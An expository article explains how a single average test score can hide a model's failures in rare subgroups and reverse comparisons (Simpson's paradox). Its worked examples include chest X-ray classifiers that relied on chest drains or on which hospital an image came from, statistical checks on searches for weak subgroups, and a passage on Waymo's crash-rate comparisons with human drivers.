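# How average test scores hide failures in particular operating conditions and reverse correlations

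## How an average over test cases hides failures and reverses trends

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers fit it to training cases, such as X-ray images labelled with a radiologist's verdict, and then want to know how often it will be wrong on other cases. They usually find out by testing it on cases they kept out of training, called the held-out test set. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes the principle as isolating test data to check whether the trained model fits new cases. Cross-validation, the other standard procedure, repeats the split between training and test cases several times and averages the results.

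Developers nearly always summarise the outcome of such a test as an aggregate score, a single performance figure for all test cases. The simplest is accuracy, which *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) defines as the number of correct responses over all test cases, divided by the number of test cases. The error rate is one minus the accuracy. Both are estimates of the generalisation error, the trained model's expected error on new cases from a stated population, which nobody can observe directly. A model has a separate generalisation error for each population, such as the patients of a particular hospital. A test set from the same source as the training data (an in-distribution test set) estimates the error for that source only. The score does not estimate the error on cases from a different source, which are called out-of-distribution.

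Even when the test set is large and a fair sample of the right population, an exactly correct aggregate score can hide very poor performance in an identifiable part of the cases. This is called masking. Such a part is a subgroup, or a scenario class if it is defined by operating conditions, such as night driving or a stopped school bus. Pooling the subgroups can also reverse a relation, so that one treatment, model or direction of a trend comes out ahead in every subgroup but behind in the total. This is called a Simpson reversal. Both effects follow from the same arithmetic.

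### Overall error as a weighted average

Take a test set of N cases and sort the cases into subgroups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Subgroup g has n_g cases, and the model gets m_g of them wrong. The overall error E is the sum of all the m_g divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by n_g gives

E = (n₁/N)(m₁/n₁) + (n₂/N)(m₂/n₂) + … = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

where p_g is the subgroup's share of the cases and e_g is the error rate within it. There is no approximation here. It is the same count of mistakes, sorted into piles.

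None of the terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total: p_g·e_g ≤ E. Dividing by the share gives the bound

e_g ≤ E / p_g

with 100% as the ceiling, since no error rate goes higher than that. The model reaches the bound when all of its mistakes fall in the one subgroup. With 10,000 test cases and 100 mistakes, the overall error is 1%. A class that makes up 2% of the cases has 200 of them, and if all 100 mistakes lie there, the model fails in that class half the time. A class that makes up 1% has 100 cases, and the model can fail on every one.

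| Share of the test cases | Highest possible error in the class if overall error is 1% | Highest possible error in the class if overall error is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

A good aggregate score is real evidence about common conditions, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. A model with 1% overall error can fail on at most 5% of a class that makes up a fifth of the cases, but it could fail on every case in a class that makes up 1% of them. Cutting the overall error tenfold would still allow total failure on classes ten times rarer. These are worst cases, and most models will not make all their mistakes in one class, but the aggregate score doesn't show whether a particular model does.

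Every imperfect model reaches the bound in one sense, because the cases it gets wrong form a group whose share is exactly E and whose error rate is 100%. Usually those cases are unrelated and have no description except "the cases this model got wrong", so the fact is uninformative. It is worrying when the group has a short description in terms of operating conditions, because those conditions will recur, perhaps many times in a row for the same user. This can happen even if nobody has labelled the condition, since the bound holds for every subgroup, but a tester can compute e_g only for the subgroups that somebody recorded.

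Fraud detection is a stock example of how a system can fail on an entire class and still score well on average. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, mentions a system that attains high accuracy by calling every transaction legitimate. If one transaction in a hundred is fraudulent, this system is 99% accurate and misses all the fraud. Somebody will notice, because the system exists to find fraud. The failure is less obvious when a classifier works on most roads but fails on an unusual one.

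Classes that are rare in the test set also tend to be rare in the training set, since developers commonly draw both from one collection. The model may well handle such a class badly, yet the class has little weight in the average that is supposed to expose the problem. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test* claims that this kind of assessment cannot detect misbehaviour caused by unbalanced or insufficient training data. That is about right for a class that makes up 1% of the data, as the table shows, but too strong as a general claim. If the neglected class is a fifth of the data and the model fails on half of it, the overall error is at least 10%, which is high enough to prompt an investigation.

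The obvious response is to report a separate figure for each class, but the estimate for a small class is unreliable. Sampling statistics can be used to work out how many cases a class needs. Separate figures also don't measure how harmful each error is. Accuracy counts every error equally, although a class with a small share of the cases may account for a large share of the harm.

### The same model with a different mix of cases

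The weighted average weights each operating condition by its share of the test set. If the model is used where those conditions occur in different proportions, its average error changes even though the model is the same.

In an invented example, a car's image classifier errs on 0.5% of daytime images and 10.5% of night-time images. Night-time images make up 5% of the test set, so the overall error is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1.0%. A delivery firm then installs the classifier in vans that do 40% of their driving after dark, and the average error becomes 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 10.5% = 4.5%. The 1.0% figure was accurate for the test's mix of day and night images, but the vans drive at night much more often than that mix assumes.

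Someone who knows the two class errors can redo this sum for any mix, but someone who knows only the 1.0% can tell only that the vans' error is between about 0.6% and 8%. If all the test mistakes happened at night, the night error would be 20% and the vans would see 8%. If none did, the daytime error would be a little over 1% and the vans would see about 0.6%. Reporting errors by class is therefore useful even when each looks acceptable, because the people who run a test rarely know every mix in which others will later use the model.

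The calculation assumes that the error within each class stays the same, which may also be false. Night on unlit country roads is a different condition from night under street lamps, and a firm that drives mostly on unlit roads will not see the 10.5% either. If the test set included unlit roads, splitting the night cases into lit and unlit roads would reduce this to another change in the shares of each class.

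### Simpson reversal

The discussion so far has covered one model with one set of shares. The reversal appears when we compare two things that each have their own shares.

Keevers gives a hypothetical table for two medical treatments, each with 100 patients. The entries are the numbers for whom the treatment succeeded.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 32 (13%) | 11 of 68 (16%) |
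| Women | 61 of 68 (90%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| All patients | 65 of 100 (65%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Treatment B has a higher success rate than treatment A with both men and women, but in the bottom row it is 23 points behind. The arithmetic is the same as in the previous paragraphs, with success rates instead of error rates. Treatment A's total is 0.32 × 12.5% + 0.68 × 89.7%, and treatment B's is 0.68 × 16.2% + 0.32 × 96.9%. Women do far better than men with either treatment, and A had more than twice as many women. Most of the gap between 65% and 42% therefore comes from the difference in patients, which outweighs the smaller difference between treatments. If each treatment had gone to 50 men and 50 women with the same success rates, A would have scored about 51% and B about 57%.

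Karl Pearson described effects of this kind in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. The name "Simpson's paradox" comes from Edward Simpson's short 1951 paper on interpreting contingency tables. In one of its examples, a treatment has a 50% success rate overall, no better than the control, but it beats the control among men and among women.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal requires the variable defining the subgroups to be related to both the outcome and the thing being compared. In Keevers's table, sex is related to both. A variable that actually influences both is a confounder. If both treatments have the same proportion of men, a reversal is impossible, because the two totals are then averages with identical weights. Large randomised trials achieve this balance approximately. A reversal also requires the two treatments' ranges of subgroup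 rates to overlap. A pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates that go into it, so if one treatment's worst subgroup did better than the other's best, no choice of shares could change the order. The ranges in Keevers's table overlap widely, since B's rate for men (16%) is far below A's rate for women (90%).

The Stanford entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which fewer than about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. It cautions that this figure depends on the sampling assumptions and that real data can be divided along many variables. The second caution seems to apply with some force to both medium-sized and large data sets, because an analyst with thirty recorded attributes has thirty chances to find a reversal when splitting by one attribute and hundreds when splitting by two.

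The more ways there are to divide a data set, the more likely it is that at least one of them reverses a comparison, regardless of how often a single random table shows a reversal.

Real examples are easy to find. The Stanford entry reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic the case fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. It also gives an example in which the shares change over time. Average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose between 1992 and 2002 but fell in every band of high-school grades. Grade inflation had raised the proportion of students with some kind of A from 31% to 41%, and each band's average dropped as its best students moved into the band above. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) uses the records of a government job-training programme. Participants earned less than non-participants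 overall, but more both among Black people and among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes to begin with, and more of them joined.

Teng and Lin also use "Simpson's paradox" for a looser pattern, in which the effect follows the overall direction in some subgroups and runs against it in others. In the strict reversal, the effect has the same direction in every subgroup and the opposite direction in the total. The looser pattern can occur without any imbalance in the subgroups' shares. It is closer to masking, except that the average hides differences in effect rather than in error.

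People find the strict version hard to believe. The Stanford entry describes a survey by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues in which only 12% of the university students correctly answered that two inequalities in the parts do not determine the inequality in the whole. Whether to base a decision on the pooled or the separate figures depends on what causes what, which cannot be determined from the counts alone.

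### Which scores can reverse when two models share a test set

It would be natural to conclude that any comparison of two models is open to the same trick. For plain accuracy on one shared test set, it is not. Both models face the same cases, so the shares are the same for both, and the difference between their overall errors is

E_A − E_B = p₁(e_A1 − e_B1) + p₂(e_A2 − e_B2) + …

If model B has the lower error in every class, every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive and model B also has the lower overall error.

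The protection depends on both models answering every case. If a model may decline cases it is unsure of, and its developers report accuracy only on the rest, the share of each class in its score depends on which cases it declined. The shares can also differ when two companies each publish a score on their own test set. Even when both models answer every case, the average can mask a failure in one class. For example, an update could raise the error from 5% to 20% in a class that makes up 1% of cases and still cut overall error from 1.0% to 0.9%, if the error on the remaining cases fell from about 0.96% to about 0.71%.

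Precision is another matter. It is the fraction of the cases a model flags as positive that really are positive, and each model chooses what it flags. An invented example, with both models running on the same test set:

| | Model A: correct flags | Model B: correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Class 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) |

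Model B has higher precision than model A in both classes but much lower precision overall, because most of B's flags fall in class 2, where most flags from either model are wrong. Precision doesn't measure how many of the positive cases a model finds. In class 1, A found 90 and B found 19, so B's higher precision in each class doesn't show that it is the better model or that the overall figure is misleading.

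A metric's denominator determines whether the ranking of two models on a shared test set can reverse when results are combined across operating conditions. Recall is the fraction of truly positive cases that a model finds. The test set fixes the number of positives, so a model with higher recall in every condition also has higher recall overall. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, cannot reverse either because, as with accuracy, every case counts once. The F1 score (or Dice coefficient) combines precision and recall as twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of positives plus the number of flags. It can reverse because the number of flags depends on the model.

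*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes a related comparison, but its parts are single cases rather than classes. It compares a metric computed once over a whole data set with the average of the same metric computed case by case. The two agree for accuracy but can differ for precision, recall, F1 and BLEU, a score for machine translation. Recall is affected here even though it is immune in the comparison between two models. The difference matters in training because the algorithm can only follow a case-by-case average. Yuan and colleagues tracked both versions of the Dice score on a paraphrase-matching task, and in 59 of 115 training steps one rose while the other fell. The same happened with BLEU in 77 of 195 steps on a translation task.

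We would expect about half if the two versions moved independently, so the case-by-case average gave almost no guidance from one step to the next on the paraphrase task. Single steps are noisy, though, and the model trained on the Dice average finished with an F1 of 89.00 on that task, only slightly below the 89.78 reached with the standard training objective.

The AUC, a score used heavily in medical studies, can reverse for a different reason. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC within one class of cases includes only pairs from that class, but the pooled AUC also includes many pairs with one case from each of two classes.

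In a hypothetical example, two hospitals have 100 patients each, with 90 ill in the first and 10 in the second. Model A scores patients only by hospital, giving everyone in the first the same high score and everyone in the second the same low one. Its scores within each hospital are all tied, which counts as an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance. Its pooled AUC is 0.90, because a random ill patient usually comes from the first hospital and a random healthy one from the second. Model B uses data about the individual patients and has an AUC of 0.6 in each hospital. Its scores for ill patients have the same distribution in both hospitals, as do its scores for healthy patients, so its pooled AUC is also 0.6. Model B is better in each hospital, but Model A has a much higher pooled AUC even though it can't distinguish ill from healthy patients within either hospital.

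### A fitted line that runs against every class

Reversals can also occur inside a single model, in the relation it picks up between an input x and an outcome y. The sign of a straight-line fit is the sign of the covariance, the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. To see what pooling does to it, split each deviation into two steps, from the case to its class mean and from the class mean to the overall mean. Multiply out and average. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean sum to zero within the class, and what remains is

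overall covariance = average covariance within the classes + covariance of the class means

with each class weighted by its share. The two terms are free to have opposite signs, and if the second is the larger it decides the direction of the line.

Here is an invented example with six cases.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Class 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

In each class, y rises by 1 whenever x rises by 1, so the slope is +1. The covariance within each class is 2/3. The class means, (2, 8) and (8, 2), lie on opposite sides of the overall mean, (5, 5), and their covariance is −9. Adding the two covariances gives a total of −8.33. Dividing this by the overall variance of x, 9.67, gives a pooled slope of about −0.86.

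By mean squared error, the usual criterion, the falling line is the right one to fit. Its error is about 2.5, whereas a line of slope +1 through the overall mean, parallel to both classes, has an error of 36. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) makes this point about misspecified models, which are too limited to represent the true relation. When the classes are similar, the parallel line minimises the squared error, but when they are far apart, a line that slopes the opposite way does better. In the example, the class means differ by 6 on x and by −6 on y, and the pooled slope is negative whenever this distance exceeds about 1.6.

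R squared, the conventional measure of fit, also looks respectable. It is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than the mean, and a negative value is worse. The pooled line has an R squared of about 0.74, so it explains about 74% of the variance. Within either class, measured against that class's own mean, R squared is about −2.7. At x = 3 in class 1, the line predicts 6.7 where the true value is 9, and always predicting the class mean of 8 would be more accurate. The line reflects the difference between the classes, but its slope has the wrong sign within each class.

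*The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder form of this problem in hydrology. It studies the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a score for river-flow models with the same formula as R squared. In its opening example, a model scores 0.77 on one stretch of a river's record, 0.75 on another that contains a flood, and 0.80 on the two together. The flood moves the overall mean away from the flow on ordinary days, which makes the mean a worse benchmark and the model look better by comparison. Klotz and colleagues show that the overall score can exceed the scores of all the parts but can never fall below all of them, and that the mean squared error does not behave this way. R squared still ranks two models on the same test set in the same order as squared error does, because both models have the same benchmark, but the score itself can make them look better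 than they are.

A held-out test would not reveal that the line slopes the wrong way. Test cases from the same source would contain the same two classes in the same proportions, so the line would again explain roughly three quarters of the variance, and a developer would have good reason to accept it by conventional standards. The negative relation is a spurious correlation, which helps prediction in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as at a site that sees only class 1.

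A richer model might avoid reversing the trend. If the class is among the inputs, the rule "x plus 6 in class 1, x minus 6 in class 2" fits all six cases exactly. In this example, even a flexible curve in x alone could fit them, because the two classes occupy different ranges of x and the curve can rise, drop and rise again. Where the ranges overlap, no function of x alone can recover both trends, so the developer needs to have recorded the class.

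## Chest X-ray classifiers that did worse on untreated patients

CXR-14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many patients in the collection already had a drain when they were X-rayed, but the labels don't record this.

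*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a short paper by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), described what this omission can hide. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) expanded it under the same title. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains unrecognised subgroups that affect how a model trains, how well it appears to perform and what happens to patients. It is a form of masking in which nobody can compute the error for a subgroup, because its cases aren't labelled as belonging to it.

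### The chest-drain result

The classifier was a neural network that John Zech had trained to reproduce CheXNet, a chest X-ray model from 2017. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to CheXNet's published figure. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that an unusually large share were patients without a drain. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then labelled the test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. At a threshold that wrongly flags half of the X-rays without pneumothorax, the network missed about 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without. When it flagged an image, it was correct 90% of the time with a drain and 60% of the time without one.

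About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so treated patients accounted for most of the overall score. That score, 0.87, is lower than the 80:20 average of the two subgroup scores, which is about 0.91. The two numbers would match if both subgroups had been ranked against the same X-rays without pneumothorax, so the comparison X-rays probably differed too.

A drain is easy to recognise because it is a dense tube with a sharp outline, while a small untreated pneumothorax is subtle enough that radiologists commonly miss it. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, and a drain predicts it well because most of the positive cases have one. The correlation is spurious, since the drain is there because somebody has already made the diagnosis. But the gap in AUC doesn't prove that the network relies on drains. Untreated cases may be harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner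 and colleagues accept that this could account for part of the difference.

Untreated patients were the smaller subgroup, but they matter more clinically. A patient with a drain is already being treated and is at little further risk, and detecting the condition at that point gives doctors no new information. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so an emergency department would want the program for untreated patients, the group on which it did worst. The test set reflected the patients with pneumothorax whom the hospital had X-rayed, so a regulator could have approved the model in good faith based on its overall score.

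### Other subgroups and the causes of poor performance

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture detector from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and a network trained on MURA, a public set of limb and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". Sensitivity in the table is the medical name for recall.

| Task | Subgroup | Share of positive cases | Score in subgroup | Overall score |
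|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Chest drain | 80% | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.87 |
| Pneumothorax | No chest drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.87 |
| Hip fracture | Cervical (in the neck of the femur) | 13% | Sensitivity 91.1% | Sensitivity 98.1% |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | Sensitivity 90.0% | Sensitivity 98.1% |
| Limb abnormality | Metal implants | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |
| Limb abnormality | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |

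The paper reports relative differences of up to 20% in its text and over 20% in its abstract. The fall from 0.94 to 0.77 is 18%, and the fall from 0.98 to 0.76 is 22%.

The hip-fracture detector had an AUC of 0.994, close to the maximum of 1. It missed roughly 12 of 643 fractures, about 7 of them among the 81 cervical fractures. The detector also did poorly on images showing degenerative joint disease, although these were the largest labelled subgroup. Their training labels were poor, because the original radiologists had marked only 60% of them as abnormal, compared with 92% of images with fractures. The researchers doubt that this gap in score would harm anyone, despite its size, since degenerative disease is seldom an urgent or unexpected finding.

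Experiments on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 everyday photographs, showed that rarity and wrong labels can each, on its own, make a network less accurate on a subgroup while only slightly lowering its accuracy on the broader class. The benchmark sorts 100 kinds of object into 20 broad classes, and the network learned only the broad ones. When the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from training, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong label cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, but lowered accuracy on their broad class by only five points.

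### Three ways to find a subgroup that has no label

One way is to complete the label scheme. Experts list the subgroups that could matter, somebody labels the test cases by subgroup, and the tester computes a score for each. The hip and limb figures came from this method. It needs expert time, but only for the test set, and it lets a professional body agree in advance on what developers must report. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) likewise recommends marking relevant subsets in test sets, such as patient groups and scanner types. The method misses any subgroup the experts didn't list, and new treatments or diseases can make a good list out of date.

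To audit errors by hand, an auditor separates the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, looks for a recognisable feature that is more common among the errors, and then labels that feature throughout the test set to measure its effect. The auditor doesn't need a list of features in advance, and this method revealed that the chest X-ray model did worse on patients without drains. But the auditor must be able to recognise the pattern, and there must be enough errors to form one. The hip detector missed only about four subtle fractures, which an auditor could easily have attributed to chance.

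Clustering starts with an algorithm that groups similar images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal features, before it produces an answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took all the test images of one class and used k-means, a standard method, to group them by these features, trying two, three, four and five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two with the largest difference in error rate, ignoring clusters of 100 images or fewer. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. A person still has to look at the images and work out what those in each cluster have in common.

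Clustering worked well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one. It failed on the limb X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and the difference for degenerative disease was similarly small. Clustering can separate only what the network's features already separate, so it may miss distinctions the network has not learned.

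### A pneumonia classifier that could use the hospital of origin

The proportion of ill patients in a subgroup can also raise a score. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The share of images labelled positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained networks on the Mount Sinai and NIH images, separately and together, and kept the Indiana images as an external test.

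| Training data | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In each row the pooled AUC is higher than the AUC at either hospital. The network trained on both hospitals had a pooled AUC of 0.931, but within each hospital its AUC was at most 0.02 higher than that of a network trained there alone.

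The prevalence figures explain most of this, as in the invented example of two hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals but only 20% of the images without pneumonia. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, and always ranks Mount Sinai higher, gets all those pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule ties and each pair counts as half right. This brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and measured 0.861.

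The networks could certainly have learned to identify the hospital, since a separate network trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and NIH. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Restricting the data to one hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell images taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

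To test whether the difference in prevalence between hospitals was raising the score, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three in Indiana, so pooling had not clearly made it a worse detector, but its AUC of 0.93 on the pooled test images greatly overstated how well it would do at a new hospital.

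*Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) found the same fault in a pooled collection of eye photographs. Every image of diabetic retinopathy came from a source that stored pictures 1,024 pixels wide, while the other six classes came from sources that used 512. Image width alone correctly indicated whether an image showed diabetic retinopathy for 11,221 of 11,223 images.

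### Searches with missing records and with image properties

The scores of the X-ray networks from 2017 and 2018 don't show how well current products perform, but labels are still scarce. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups and fewer than 4% gave any information on race or ethnicity.

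Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to fill in missing records by predicting them from the image. Their method, CAPRA, estimates a list of attributes, such as age band, sex and image quality, for every image. It corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of images whose true attributes are on record. Testers can then sort unlabelled images by the estimates and look for errors. The researchers also used the estimates in five training methods designed to improve performance on the worst-performing subgroup, and tested them on eye photographs, skin photographs and chest X-rays. Accuracy in that subgroup improved in 14 of 15 comparisons.

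The exception was detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The best method reached 77.7% in its worst subgroup without CAPRA and 74.5% with it, and no other combination beat 77.7%. CAPRA's groups also matched the recorded direction of the X-ray beam only 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a method that clusters maps of the image regions the network uses. CAPRA is in effect a less laborious way to complete the label scheme, and like the scheme itself, it would miss chest drains unless somebody had put them on the list.

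In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) cluster images by how their signal divides between broad shading and fine detail, which depends on things like the scanner and the processing. This requires no list and no features from the classifier. They trained their networks on one American collection and tested them on three others. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups matched for size and proportion of ill patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.645, while no group split by age, sex or view had an AUC below 0.824.

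The 0.645 needs careful interpretation because it equals the figure for the "outlier" group, which the researchers made by merging every cluster of fewer than ten images. That group is a mix of unusual images rather than one operating condition. The researchers also picked it as the worst group using the same images that they used to score it. Still, the outlier group did worse than the whole test set in seven of nine combinations of disease and collection, by up to 0.21, and slightly better in the other two.

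### Whether a long enough search always finds a bad subgroup

A sceptic can object that such searches will always find a weak subgroup. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly 10% of cases of every kind, and a tester splits 10,000 test cases into 200 groups of 50. The average group contains five errors, but there is an 85% probability that at least one group contains 11 or more by chance. The tester would then report a subgroup with an error rate of at least 22%, even though the model has no weak spot. Testing each group for statistical significance at the usual 5% level would not help much, since about 10 of the 200 groups would pass by chance.

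Comparing subclasses with random groups answers part of the objection. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class of CIFAR-100, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the original variation was real. This kind of control shows that a search has found more than noise overall, but it doesn't show that the result for any particular subgroup is real, least of all for the worst one.

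That requires fresh data. Before searching for subgroups, the tester splits the cases into two parts, keeping all images of one patient in the same part, and searches only one of them. The tester then writes down a fixed rule for deciding whether a case belongs to the subgroup, and measures the subgroup's error on the other part. If the group looked bad by luck, its error rate will usually return to the average. In the example above, the unlucky group would have less than a 1% chance of producing 11 errors in another 50 cases. The more subgroups the tester checks this way, the stronger the evidence for each must be. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests.

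Bissoto and colleagues applied this design to a network that detects enlarged hearts. They trained it on 178,684 chest X-rays, formed 15 clusters from a second set of 22,263, and measured accuracy on a third set of 22,281 assigned to those clusters. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images after a Bonferroni correction. Because the clusters were formed and tested on different images, luck in the search cannot explain these differences.

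However, a subgroup that replicates on fresh data can still be uninformative. The clustering used the network's own predictions as well as image features, and the group with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the network classified as positive. About 39% of those images showed no enlarged heart, so the group's accuracy is close to the network's precision and would replicate on any number of new test sets. This was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from the rest, but selecting images with similar scores tends to lower the AUC by itself. A group built from a model's predictions can come close to the trivial subgroup of cases that the model got wrong.

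Heavy men were over-represented in another cluster, where the network detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts (±10 percentage points), compared with 47% across the whole test set. Sorting patients by recorded weight would not have revealed this failure, because sensitivity among the most obese patients was also 47%.

The chest-drain result does not meet this standard because the researchers seem to have found the pattern and measured it on the same test set. There are still good reasons to believe it. The difference was large, the explanation is plausible, and Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a network might learn to detect chest tubes in the NIH images. Repeating the measurement on new patients would settle the question more reliably than these reasons do.

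A subgroup's higher error rate may be real even if the confirmation test fails to detect it. If the true error rate were 22% in a subgroup and 10% elsewhere, a single test at the 5% level on 50 fresh cases would detect the difference about 69% of the time. Correcting for ten candidate subgroups would lower that to about 42%. Rare subgroups supply few fresh cases, so the correction is especially likely to hide their failures. Where missed cases could be fatal, as with an untreated pneumothorax, it is sensible to follow an inconclusive test by collecting more of those cases before anyone relies on the model.

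## Automated driving: crash rates, road types and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, while the company's published crash rates were far below those of human drivers. The chest drains escaped notice because nobody had recorded them, but any engineer would think to list a stopped school bus, since the law requires drivers to stop for it.

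### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers. The figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's vehicles had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which any airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent (0.29 against 1.61 per million miles), and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent (0.01 against 0.21).

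The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis used, and leaves out freeways. An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

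Human injury-crash rates in these cities range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The overall benchmark of 3.77 averages the five city rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each. Waymo also adjusts each city's rate towards the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo's advantage therefore can't come from driving in safer cities, and it appears in all five, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

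Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's warnings that it almost never snows in these areas and that the comparison can't account for some factors, such as the time of day. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

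Waymo calculates the 95% confidence intervals for crash rates in its charts with an exact Poisson method, a standard way of treating counts of rare events. Its rates imply about 182 injury crashes, for which the method gives 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, or a reduction of 79% to 85% if we treat the benchmark as exact. The figures imply only three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, and the interval for that reduction is wider, at 85% to 99%. These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily put an interval on the correction for unreported crashes.

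Some of the city figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they rest on small counts. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet with the same serious crash rate as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. The table gives the number of injury crashes of each of the main types.

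| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles, sideways contact | 68 | 12 | −82% |
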